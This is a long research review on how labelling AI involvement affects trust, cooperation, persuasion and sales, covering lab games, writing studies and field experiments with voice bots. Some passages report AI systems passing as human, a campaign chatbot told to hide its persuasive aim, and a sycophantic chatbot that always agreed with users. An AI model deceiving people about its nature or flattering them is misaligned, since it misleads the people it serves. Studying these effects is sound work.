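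It also assumes that the scores of 0.71 and 0.63 carry over to a different group of people. Players in the open conditions made their two choices side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat humans and ChatGPT differently, while players in the secret condition made only one choice. Part of the apparent failure to discount unknown partners may therefore come from how the researchers asked.

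Even a score of 0.68 would show only that people were consistent with their own reactions to known partners, not that those reactions were justified. Trusting ChatGPT less was sensible in the trust game, since it returned little. Trusting it less in the stag hunt was a mistake, because it always cooperated, and players earned eight units by cooperating with it but five by holding back. The prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret, because a player who defects against ChatGPT may expect it to defect, or may expect it to cooperate and want to exploit it.

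The result for unknown partners also differs from the replicant effect, in which people who believe that some authors are human and some are AI put less trust in those they suspect are AI. Players here saw no message that could raise suspicion and knew only that ChatGPT might be deciding.

### What the label does

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner, either a human or a bot. The bot ran on S++, a learning algorithm built for repeated games, and could not chat. Unlike Dvorak and colleagues, who told their players the truth, the researchers told about half of the participants that a human partner was a bot or that a bot was human. This let them separate the effect of what a partner was from the effect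 of what people believed it to be.

Players cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, because the bots' algorithm, S++, was better at keeping cooperation going. But players who thought they were playing a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whatever the partner really was, which was enough to cancel the bot's advantage. A bot presented as human got more cooperation than a real human did, while a bot presented as a bot got less until late in the game, when cooperation between humans had declined.

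The penalty persisted over fifty rounds of play. It also persisted when another 190 players were told that people do better if they treat the bot as a human. However, the players may have had little chance to see how cooperative the bot could be. When a partner defects, the bot's algorithm, S++, lowers its target payoff and then becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Suspicious players could therefore have helped to produce the mediocre partner they expected.

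Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, ran an experiment with only human players. In groups of three, 2,234 people in the United States bargained over 12 points, and any two could agree on a split. Some players were labelled as AI on the other players' screens and did not know it. In groups with both human and AI labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. They were left out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from smaller shares in agreements that included them.

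The penalty was nearly the same whether the instructions described the AI as independent (£0.160 per round) or as acting for a human (£0.148). Someone who sends an AI to negotiate may therefore get a worse deal even if it bargains as they would.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes this "machine penalty" as a recurrent finding, but it does not appear in every setting. In the group game of *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players saw only the group's combined contributions, and labelling one member as AI made no detectable difference. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2. Cooperation rose from 49% without communication to 84% when players could chat with the model beforehand, and was then no lower than with a human partner. A label may matter most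 when people know little else about their partner. If so, games without communication would be a limited guide to how customers behave in long support chats.

### Promises that ChatGPT may have written

In many ordinary exchanges, people know they are dealing with a human, but AI may have written that person's words. Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues studied this in *Trust in times of AI* (2023), with 1,082 people playing a version of the trust game. Player A could take a safe £1.25 or trust player B. If A trusted, B could keep £3.50 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B £2.50 and gave A a five-in-six chance of £3. If A received nothing, A could not tell whether B had kept the money or had rolled the die and A had been unlucky.

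In one group, B could send A a message first. In another, B could write a message or choose one of five promises that ChatGPT had written. Both players knew about these promises and knew that readers in an earlier test had struggled to recognise them as AI-written.

| Messages available to B | A trusted | B rolled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 46% |
| B's own | 56% | 66% |
| B's own or ChatGPT's | 51% | 76% |

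The ready-made promises made B players more trustworthy, but A players did not trust them more. Trust fell from 56% to 51%, which could be chance, but it should have risen with trustworthiness. A earns £2.50 on average if B rolls, so trusting beats the safe £1.25 whenever more than half of the B players roll. With 76% rolling, trusting was worth about £1.90 on average. About half of the A players still declined to trust, which is undertrust, though they could not know the true rate.

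The increase in rolling came with many more promises. When B players could leave the writing to ChatGPT, 82% made a promise, compared with 56% when they had to write their own. They kept their promises about equally often in both groups (78% and 79%). Bogliacino and colleagues expected less trustworthy people to leave the promising to ChatGPT, but found no sign of it. Recipients believed promises slightly less when ChatGPT might have written them (57% compared with 62%).

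Silence hurt B more when B could have sent a ready-made promise. Only nine of 32 A players trusted a B who sent nothing, although about two-thirds of these silent partners rolled. The numbers are small, but the reaction makes sense, because a person who doesn't make a promise when it takes only one click appears to be avoiding it.

### Paying to punish people who used AI

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would pay to punish others for using AI. One group of workers counted emojis in five pictures for a £1 bonus, and some of them could click a button to get an LLM's answer. Then 491 other people in the UK each received 40 pence, which they could keep or spend on destroying the workers' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed five pence and gained the spender nothing. All the workers had answered everything correctly,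 so nobody was punishing wrong answers.

On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used the LLM for all five tasks and about 10% of the bonus of workers who had no access to it, so some of the destruction had nothing to do with AI. Punishing the heaviest users cost participants only about seven pence on average, so this is evidence that they disapproved enough to give up a small sum. Participants who often used LLMs themselves increased their punishment less as a worker's use rose.

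The experiment also tested denials. Participants destroyed 11.5% of the bonus when workers said they had not used the LLM, and 9.7% when participants could see that workers had not used it. Niszczota and Grützner interpret the difference as distrust of the denial. The difference is statistically significant in their main comparison but is less than two percentage points, and participants did not punish workers who denied use significantly more than workers without access. Participants also judged denials alongside admissions, which may have made them more suspicious than usual.

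The game measures resentment of a shortcut more than trust in a partner, and counting emojis is almost entirely a test of effort. Still, it shows why people might hide their use of AI even when the work is correct. Some of Dvorak's players may have done so when they delegated more in secret.

### The case against transparency, and the reply

Dvorak and colleagues concluded in their preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), that transparency had "a detrimental effect on welfare". They estimated that people's reactions to ChatGPT cut average expected earnings by 6%. In the published paper, they argue more cautiously that disclosure rules need support from measures that build public trust, such as independent testing of AI systems. Companies face a similar tension when disclosing a bot reduces their sales.

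The 6% figure compares two humans who treat each other as humans with two humans who each believe they face ChatGPT. It isolates the human reaction and leaves out ChatGPT's own decisions, so it does not measure the full effect of transparency. When Dvorak and colleagues included those decisions, average earnings were higher than without AI in the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and ultimatum game, and lower in the coordination game. Under transparency, people also know when they are dealing with a human. With 38% of decisions openly delegated, the average index score across both kinds of partner is 0.62 × 0.71 + 0.38 × 0.63 = 0.68, only 0.03 below the score under secrecy.

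One reply is that cooperation gained through a false belief may not last. This concern applies most directly to the bots that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues presented as human. Dvorak's players knew that ChatGPT might be making the decisions, so they were not deceived, but they received no feedback and so could not learn from experience.

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with feedback, involving 975 people. In each round, a player with ten points read messages from two candidates, then invested in one of them or kept the points. The experimenters tripled any investment, and the chosen candidate returned a share. In the mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. The bots returned about 19 points on average, and the humans returned about 11.

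When identities were hidden, players chose humans and bots about equally often, even though the bots wrote messages more than twice as long. Players expected about 13 points from humans and 14 from bots, but someone who could not tell them apart should have expected about 15 from either. Players therefore failed to distinguish the two and also underestimated the candidates overall. Jiang and colleagues' model of how players learned suggests that they attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' selfishness to bots.

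Showing identities at first made players less likely to choose bots. In the first two rounds with identities shown, players chose bots 36% of the time and humans 53%, although they did not expect bots to return less. In the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. Jiang and colleagues' shorter account of the first two experiments, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), reports that players fell 3.89 points short of the best available payoff when identities were hidden and 2.68 points short when they were shown.

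When identities were hidden, players became more likely to keep their points over the 18 rounds of the third experiment, especially those whose expectations were most mistaken. This supports the claim that cooperation under uncertainty can decline, but the effect was modest, since players still invested about 90% of the time in the second half.

Ishowo-Oloko's players, by contrast, never overcame their bias against known bots. They had a single partner throughout and could not compare bots with humans, and the bot adapted to their suspicion. Jiang's bots did not learn, and players could see what each kind of candidate returned. Disclosure therefore seems to help when people get enough clear feedback to learn from, which a customer who contacts a company once a year does not. Jiang's bots were also unusually generous. If bots were less trustworthy than humans, labels would help people avoid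 them, and hiding their identity would protect the bots and harm their partners.

The other reply is that deception takes away the partner's choice, however much both sides earn. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept this and argue that the people who deal with bots must decide whether bots may pass as human. But a bot cannot ask permission at the start of each conversation without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen to prevent discrimination. The analogy fits Dvorak's secret condition better than their own experiment, because a jury knows about the screen and is told nothing false about the player.

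In Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum suggests that people should be able to find out afterwards that they dealt with a bot. For a simple customer-service question, though, she would "just want to get my answer". Finding out later would let people complain or correct their expectations, but not refuse the conversation. Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), thinks people should have a right to know by default in most situations, and at the very least when the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

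## Experiments on labels and suspicion in messages, profiles and conversation

In the money games, players knew a partner mostly by a label and a series of choices. In messages, profiles and chats, people also see the partner's words, which can make them suspicious with or without a label. Some experiments in these settings attach a true label, such as a banner disclosing that the partner is a chatbot. Others attach a false label, for instance by presenting a person's writing as AI-generated. A third group attaches no label and tests whether readers become suspicious on their own.

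### Closeness to a partner labelled human or AI

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used both true and false labels. Their 492 participants, all university students, exchanged written answers with a partner for about 15 minutes. The questions came from the Fast Friends Procedure, in which strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Some participants made small talk, while others had "deep talk" about subjects such as their most treasured memory. The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance. Six sets came from students in a laboratory, and six came from PaLM 2, an older Google model that had generated six fictional students and their answers.

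Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles, with more overlap giving a higher score. When everyone believed the partner was human, closeness after deep talk averaged 4.48 with the AI and 3.85 with real humans. After small talk, real humans scored higher, 4.33 to 3.82, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI's answers to the deep questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back because a stranger might misuse what they reveal, a risk that doesn't apply to a model. The students in the laboratory were also told to answer within 90 seconds, and were not told to try to make a friend.

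The researchers told another 170 participants that their deep-talk partner was an AI, which was true for only about half of them. Average closeness was 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label. Participants given the AI label also wrote answers that were about 8% shorter. Judging by the published averages, they felt about as close to the real AI as to the mislabelled humans (roughly 3.7 for both).

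The paper's full title adds that the AI did better "only when labelled as human". The averages fit that claim, but the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (*p* = 0.155). The evidence that an AI label reduces closeness is therefore stronger than the evidence that it removes the AI's advantage. Closeness is also different from trust, which Kleinert and colleagues had planned to measure with a trust game, but 47% of participants sent the maximum, leaving too little variation to analyse.

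### The disclosure penalty

The lower scores for partners labelled AI are an example of the disclosure penalty, the drop in trust, liking or purchases when AI involvement is disclosed but the content stays the same. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this penalty, with more than 5,000 participants and tasks including communication, data analysis and art. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Schilke says trust declined significantly in each experiment (Eller College of Management, *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*).

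Rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss of trust, which also occurred when disclosure was mandatory and when people already knew about the AI use. The loss was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to legitimacy, meaning whether others see a way of working as proper.

Disclosure reduced trust less than exposure by a third party did, as Schilke and Reimann also found. Whether that gives senders a reason to be honest depends on the chance of being caught. If disclosure reduces trust by *d*, exposure reduces it by *e*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, then silence reduces trust by *q* × *e* on average. Silence therefore preserves more trust than disclosure whenever *q* is below *d*/*e*. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure, a sender who cares only about being trusted does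 better to stay silent unless exposure is more likely than not.

PsyPost's *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* describes research in which people who directly compared open and secret AI use viewed open use more favourably. This is compatible with the disclosure penalty, because people making that comparison know about the secret use, whereas someone who receives a secretly AI-written message does not.

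In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) of the University of Michigan measured the penalty for using AI to write personal messages. They asked 647 adults in the United States to imagine receiving an email of about 230 words from someone called Alex, who was either a friend expressing gratitude, an applicant for a nanny job, an applicant for a data analyst job, or a colleague giving feedback. ChatGPT had written all the emails, with minimal editing. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness and skill, which the researchers combined into a score with an average of about zero. Alex scored 0.39 among participants who believed that Alex had written every word, and −0.94 among those who believed that Alex had generated the whole email with AI and changed nothing. The difference of 1.69 standard deviations is very large for an experiment of this kind.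 Some people in the AI group called Alex lazy or insincere.

Few senders paste in a whole message unread, so it is more realistic to study what happens when AI does part of the work. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan rate the writers of various texts. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%, and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had in fact produced every text. Ratings fell further as the stated share rose. Asking the same questions twice may have hinted that the answers ought to change, but that does not explain why larger stated shares led to larger drops.

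The drop in perceived trustworthiness, caring and likability was larger for letters to friends and similar messages than for factual descriptions, but the drop in perceived competence was smaller. Readers apparently thought the author should have written the letter personally, however well the AI had done it. Participants who knew more about AI lowered their ratings less. Readers were also more tolerant when AI only assisted. Of 929 comments, 183 described the AI's role as appropriate, and about two-thirds of those concerned texts with a stated AI share below half. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, however, found an "AI penalty" for AI-assisted as well as wholly AI-written messages in a survey experiment with 547 people.

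Zhu and Molnar's second experiment supports the idea that people react to missing effort. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants thought AI users had put in less mental effort and that the text reflected the users' feelings less accurately. In Zhu and Molnar's analysis, these two judgements fully accounted for the penalty for using AI.

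### Labels and persuasion

An AI label might hurt a policy argument less than a thank-you letter, because an argument can be good even if nobody worked hard on it. Early findings conflicted. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments labelled AI significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled human. In another, disclosing that AI was involved made little difference to how persuasive people found messages tailored to their personality.

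In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some messages were attributed to an expert AI model, some to a human policy expert, and some had no label. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.04 points less among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, a difference that could be chance. The data are compatible with the AI label lowering support by almost three points or raising it by almost one, relative to the human label. Compared with no label, the AI label had an estimated effect of only 0.11 points. Among older readers, the AI label did seem to make the messages less persuasive, by about three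 points relative to the human label.

In one experiment, labelling a live chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the UK chat with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The bot shifted their views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with an AI label before and during the chat. The label could hardly have had much effect, though, because 98–99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group also remembered seeing a label, although they had not been shown one.

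This experiment is therefore weak evidence about AI that passes as human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite more relevant work by Boissin and colleagues, in which dialogues with an AI were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw both the label and the bot's instructions to argue for a particular position and hide its aim of persuading. In this group, the shift fell to 6.3 points, and participants found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The experiment does not show which part of the disclosure mattered most, but the instruction to hide the aim may have been especially off-putting.

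In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), even a general warning before the conversation helped people resist persuasion by an LLM. Warnings have worked less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust, but did not reliably change how right they thought they were or whether they intended to make amends. In Lee and See's terms, the warning reduced trust more clearly than reliance.

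### When nobody mentions AI

Most everyday messages arrive without any statement about AI. Zhu and Molnar imitated this by giving one group Alex's email without telling them how Alex had written it. These participants gave Alex an average of 0.43, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.39 given when participants knew that a human had written the email. They evidently did not hold the possibility of AI use against Alex.

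Another group learned that the email could be entirely Alex's work or entirely a chatbot's. Alex's score fell to 0.13, although nobody had accused Alex of anything. If people weigh the two possibilities by how likely they think each is, this score reveals their suspicion *s*:

0.13 = (1 − *s*) × 0.39 + *s* × (−0.94)

The result is a suspicion of about 19%. Zhu and Molnar consider this naive, because 46% of their participants had used AI for a message in the previous two weeks. But the 46% is a share of people, not of messages. Participants reported using AI this way on an average of 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16% of days, and they presumably wrote other messages without AI on those days. A suspicion of 19% could therefore be about right, or too high. The finding that people had no suspicion without a reminder does not depend on this comparison.

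Dolan reports that the second experiment repeated the result seven months later with 654 new participants and different texts, including a dating profile and an apology for a cancelled dinner. Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day penalised disclosed AI use slightly less than others did, but were no more sceptical when nobody had disclosed anything.

### The replicant effect

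Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues (2019) studied suspicion in an earlier series of experiments with profiles of Airbnb hosts. People distrusted authors they suspected of being AI, but only when they believed that the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing. The researchers named this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Humans had written all the profiles, so every "AI" label and every suspicion of AI authorship was wrong.

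In the first experiment, 389 people rated ten hosts on a scale from 0 to 100 for whether they would keep a clean home, care about their guests and deal honestly. Half the profiles came from hosts whom people in an earlier study had trusted most, and half from those they had trusted least. One group believed the hosts had written the profiles. The other watched a short video of an invented AI system and believed it had written all the profiles. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.64.

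The second experiment used the same profiles, but participants were told that AI had written some and the hosts had written the others. The researchers kept about 200 people's answers after removing careless ones. Participants rated how likely each profile was to be AI-generated on a six-point scale. Each step towards "definitely AI-generated" went with a trust rating about 2.5 points lower for hosts whom people generally trusted, but only about 0.8 points lower for less trusted hosts. This does not show that suspicion caused the distrust, because participants who disliked a profile might have been quicker to attribute it to AI.

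The third experiment dealt with this problem by using 30 new profiles that other people had already judged AI-like or human-like. It randomly assigned 208 participants to four groups. The control group believed that all the hosts had written their own profiles, while the other three believed that people had written some and AI had written others. One of these three groups saw no labels, another saw labels on the AI-like profiles, and the third had to guess whether a person or AI had written each profile before rating the host. The average ratings can be calculated from the published statistical model.

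| Condition | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| All supposedly human | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| Mixed, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Mixed, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Mixed, readers had to guess | 69.4 | 66.2 |

The AI-like profiles started with a small advantage but lost it once participants believed that people had written some profiles and AI had written others. The effect was strongest when participants had to guess who wrote each profile. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people distrusted suspected AI even without being asked to look for it, but the evidence for this is weaker. Without labels or guessing, ratings of the AI-like profiles fell by less than one point compared with the control group. Much of the change in the gap between the two types came from the human-like profiles, whose ratings rose by about two points, and that rise could be chance.

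In the group that had to guess, hosts scored 78.3 when participants felt certain that a human had written the profile and 61.7 when they felt certain that an AI had. This 16.6-point gap is much larger than any difference in the table, probably in part because participants tended to attribute profiles they disliked to AI.

### Suspicion in live conversation

A live conversation gives people more evidence than a profile, but they can still suspect the wrong partner. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), 219 pairs of strangers discussed a policy issue in a messaging app for about seven minutes. The app offered some participants "smart replies", short AI-generated answers that they could send with one click. Participants could not see whether their partner's messages were smart replies. Afterwards,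 the researchers explained smart replies and asked participants how often they thought their partner had used them.

People's guesses about how much their partner used smart replies were weakly correlated with actual use (0.22). People who suspected more use rated their partner as less cooperative, less friendly and more dominant. This held after the researchers controlled for the partner's actual use, so people who had typed everything themselves also got worse ratings if they seemed to be using AI.

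Actual use of smart replies had the opposite effect, improving ratings of the partner's cooperation and friendliness. Hohenstein and colleagues could estimate this causal effect because the app offered smart replies at random. Smart replies tend to be positive in tone, and participants whose partners used them also wrote more positively.

The evidence that suspected AI use harms impressions of a partner is weaker than the evidence that actual use improves them. Hohenstein and colleagues randomised who could use smart replies but not who was suspected of using them, and they asked about suspicion only after the chat. A curt or evasive partner might have seemed both unfriendly and automated. The experiment does show that people can respond well to AI-generated replies even when they dislike what they believe to be AI.

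### Experts who trusted disclosed text more

In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), disclosure seemed to raise trust. Sixty-nine people with knowledge of machine learning, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate, evaluated abstracts, the summaries that open research papers. Some were the authors' originals, some were originals edited by an LLM (Llama 3.1 8B), and some were written entirely by that LLM. Half the participants knew which kind they were reading and half had to guess. The table gives average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

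| Abstract | Readers had to guess | Readers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, LLM-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Entirely LLM-generated | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Average trust was significantly above neutral for all three kinds of abstract when readers knew the source, and for none when they had to guess. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that transparency itself may drive trust, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the groups differ. The apparent gain from knowing the source came almost entirely from abstracts with a human author. For fully generated abstracts, average trust was 0.54 when readers knew the source and 0.51 when they had to guess.

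This suggests instead that disclosure helped people whose work had been under suspicion. Readers who had to guess the source were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what would be expected by chance. They suspected LLM involvement about equally in all three kinds of abstract, and sometimes took clumsy human phrasing as a sign of AI. They often commented on clues to authorship, whereas readers who knew the source wrote more about evidence and results.

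The experts also did not see AI editing as a fault. When readers who knew the sources compared all three versions of an abstract, 55% preferred the LLM-edited one. All the participants had used LLMs, and an abstract is meant to convey findings, so readers had less reason than Alex's friends to care who chose the words.

### An explanation for the conflict

One explanation could reconcile many of these results. People assume that a message comes from a human unless something makes them think of AI. Once they believe that some messages come from humans and others from AIs, they look for signs of AI in each message and think less of senders whose messages seem to show them, including senders who wrote every word themselves.

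Both Michigan experiments fit the idea that people assume a human author, as do Dvorak's money games, in which players treated unknown partners much like humans. Gallegos's study seems to fit less well, because 31% of readers without a label said that the policy message was AI-generated and only 39% said it was human. However, the researchers had asked them, and the question may have created the suspicion. The participants who recognised Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's unlabelled chatbot did so without being asked. People therefore seem to assume a human author when a message appears to come from a person, but not when they read a polished argument in a chat window. Outside experiments, readers may also raise the possibility of AI authorship themselves, as some do in book reviews.

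The Airbnb experiments fit the claim about suspicion, and so does the fall in Alex's score when the email could have been either kind. Experts who had to guess also trusted human-written abstracts less, which fits the claim too, though with only 69 participants this could be chance. Hohenstein's results are compatible with the claim but cannot show which is the cause and which the effect. One of Akpinar's results does not fit, since experts who guessed that an abstract was AI-generated did not trust it significantly less. But they made that guess only ten times, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

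The disclosure penalty is harder to reconcile with the replicant effect as Jakesch and colleagues described it. Zhu and Molnar's participants each rated one email, and Kleinert's each had one partner. Nobody told them that humans and AIs were mixed, yet the AI label lowered their ratings. In the first Airbnb experiment, a similar label had no effect.

The difference may come from what the label revealed about the sender. In the first Airbnb experiment, the website provided the AI system to all its hosts, so an AI-written profile showed nothing about a particular host's diligence. Alex could have written the email personally, as people expect of a friend, but chose not to. On this view, the penalty depends on whether the reader believes that other senders in the same position would have done the work themselves, even if the experiment shows only one message. If so, the penalty should shrink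 once people know that everyone uses AI for a certain kind of message. None of these experiments tested that with personal messages, and in an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

This explanation mostly doesn't apply to the persuasion studies. AI labels had little effect on persuasion even when most readers believed the labels, probably because people could judge the arguments without judging the author.

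If the explanation is right, a general notice that "some of these messages may be AI-generated" would hurt honest writers and protect those who used AI. In the Michigan data, an honest Alex's score falls from 0.39 to 0.13 when the reader becomes uncertain, while the score of an Alex who used AI rises to the same 0.13 from −0.94 under full disclosure. Reliable labels on individual messages would reverse both changes, but labels that depend on senders' honesty would mostly penalise those who admit to using AI.

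### Short texts and lasting relationships

Most of these ratings are weak evidence about how AI affects people who know each other. Participants judged an imaginary friend from one email, a host from no more than 58 words, or a stranger after a few minutes. Between real friends, a shared history may outweigh one suspiciously polished apology, and the recipient can phone and ask about it. Zhu and Molnar's participants had no history with Alex and nothing to lose by misjudging Alex. Kleinert's participants could not ask follow-up questions, because the researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance.

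The review *Human 2.0?* notes that studies of people using AI in real time have more mixed results than studies of hypothetical messages. But Hohenstein's pairs were strangers too, and even the romance-scam study covered only a week. In a long friendship, AI use may go unnoticed for many messages before it is discovered. Schilke and Reimann's comparison suggests that such a discovery would reduce trust more than early disclosure, but their experiments do not show how much of that trust a friend could regain.

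## Field experiments on telling customers that they are dealing with a bot

Participants in the label experiments knew that researchers were studying them, and most lost nothing by rating a sender lower. A field experiment takes place inside a working business. The company randomly chooses which customers get a bot, or which are told that it is a bot, and records who hangs up and who buys. Customers spend their own money and usually do not know that they are in a study, so they have no reason to give the answer a researcher seems to want. But nobody asks them what they believe. A customer who is told nothing about a bot may assume that the caller is human, suspect a machine or never think about it, and sales records do not show which.

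### A bot that sold well until customers knew

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment, in which a financial services company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Proficient or inexperienced human workers called some customers, and a voice bot called the rest. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (INFORMS, 2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, those called by the bot learned that it was a bot at the start of the call, after the conversation, after a purchase, or not at all.

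The undisclosed bot sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. A one-sentence disclosure at the start of the call cut the purchase rate by 79.7%. These figures imply that the disclosed bot sold about 4 × (1 − 0.797) = 0.81 times as much as an inexperienced worker.

Customers who knew about the bot were curt and ended their calls sooner. They also thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, and Luo and colleagues propose that this is why they bought less. The difference in purchases remained after the researchers accounted for hang-ups, so hang-ups alone do not explain it.

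The loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and smaller when disclosure came late. Part of the benefit of late disclosure arises because telling customers about the bot after they buy can't prevent the purchase. Disclosure between the conversation and the purchase is a fairer test, because the customer has heard the bot and can still refuse. The press release applies the 79.7% figure to any disclosure before a purchase, whether before or after the conversation.

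The bot was scripted and predated LLMs, and the calls were highly structured. Customers who expected it to know less than a person may have been right about questions outside the script, even if few asked any.

### Truck drivers and a voice that hesitates

The loss was much smaller when a bot offered people work. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. A bot phoned each driver, described a load and asked whether the driver could take it. To sound more human, some versions used interjections such as "well" and "gosh", filler words such as "um", or both.

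The table shows how each version changed the results, in percentage points, compared with a plain voice that disclosed nothing. The figures come from the online appendix by Xu and colleagues.

| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers willing to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voice, disclosed | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Filler words | +7.3 | +19.7 |
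| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections and fillers, disclosed | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

With the plain voice, disclosure reduced responses but had no detectable effect on how many drivers were willing to take the load. Judging by the published estimates, roughly 85% of drivers responded to the plain voice without disclosure, and 35% were willing. If the drivers who dropped out had been as interested as the others, the share willing should have fallen by four to five percentage points. The data rule out a fall of more than about 2.4 points, so disclosure seems to have driven away mainly drivers who would have said no.

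With the humanlike voice, disclosure reduced responses by about 5.5 points, half as much as with the plain voice. Xu and colleagues suggest that drivers trusted the humanlike bot more, and found that drivers told it more about themselves. The hesitations may also have made some drivers doubt or forget the disclosure.

The disclosure was ambiguous. The disclosed bot introduced itself as *zhineng kefu*, which the researchers translate as "AI customer service" but which literally means "intelligent customer service". In the sample calls, it then described itself as the company's dispatcher, as the undisclosed bot did. The experiment also predates LLM voice agents, since a working paper, *Chatbots in Logistics*, described it in December 2022.

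### When a person takes over from a bot

*Management Science*, which published the truck study, also published an experiment in which customers made the opposite mistake. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied 138 customer service agents and more than 250,000 online chats, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. The agents were human, but an AI tool suggested replies to them. The company gave agents the tool on different, randomly chosen dates, and the data run from December 2020 to November 2021, according to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*.

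With the tool, agents replied 22% faster and wrote more empathetic messages, and customers' mood improved. But many customers reached an agent only after a chatbot had failed to solve their problem. If the agent replied very quickly, these customers suspected that they were still talking to the bot, and slower replies improved their mood. Companies therefore have a reason to delay their human agents' replies so that the agents seem human. Designers also delay bots' replies for this purpose, as Jones and Bergen did in their Turing test, which makes reply speed a less reliable clue.

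Some companies put a chatbot and human employees behind a single chat window, and customers can't see who is answering. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a company tells customers about the employees. In a field experiment and an online one, customers who knew employees were involved wrote messages more like those they would send to a person, because they wanted to make a good impression. The chatbot could then handle fewer of their requests, which left the employees with more work.

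### Field tests with LLM agents

Job applicants have been surprisingly willing to talk to an LLM. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than the human ones, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who had the choice picked the AI. However, applicants rated the AI as less natural than a human, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews.

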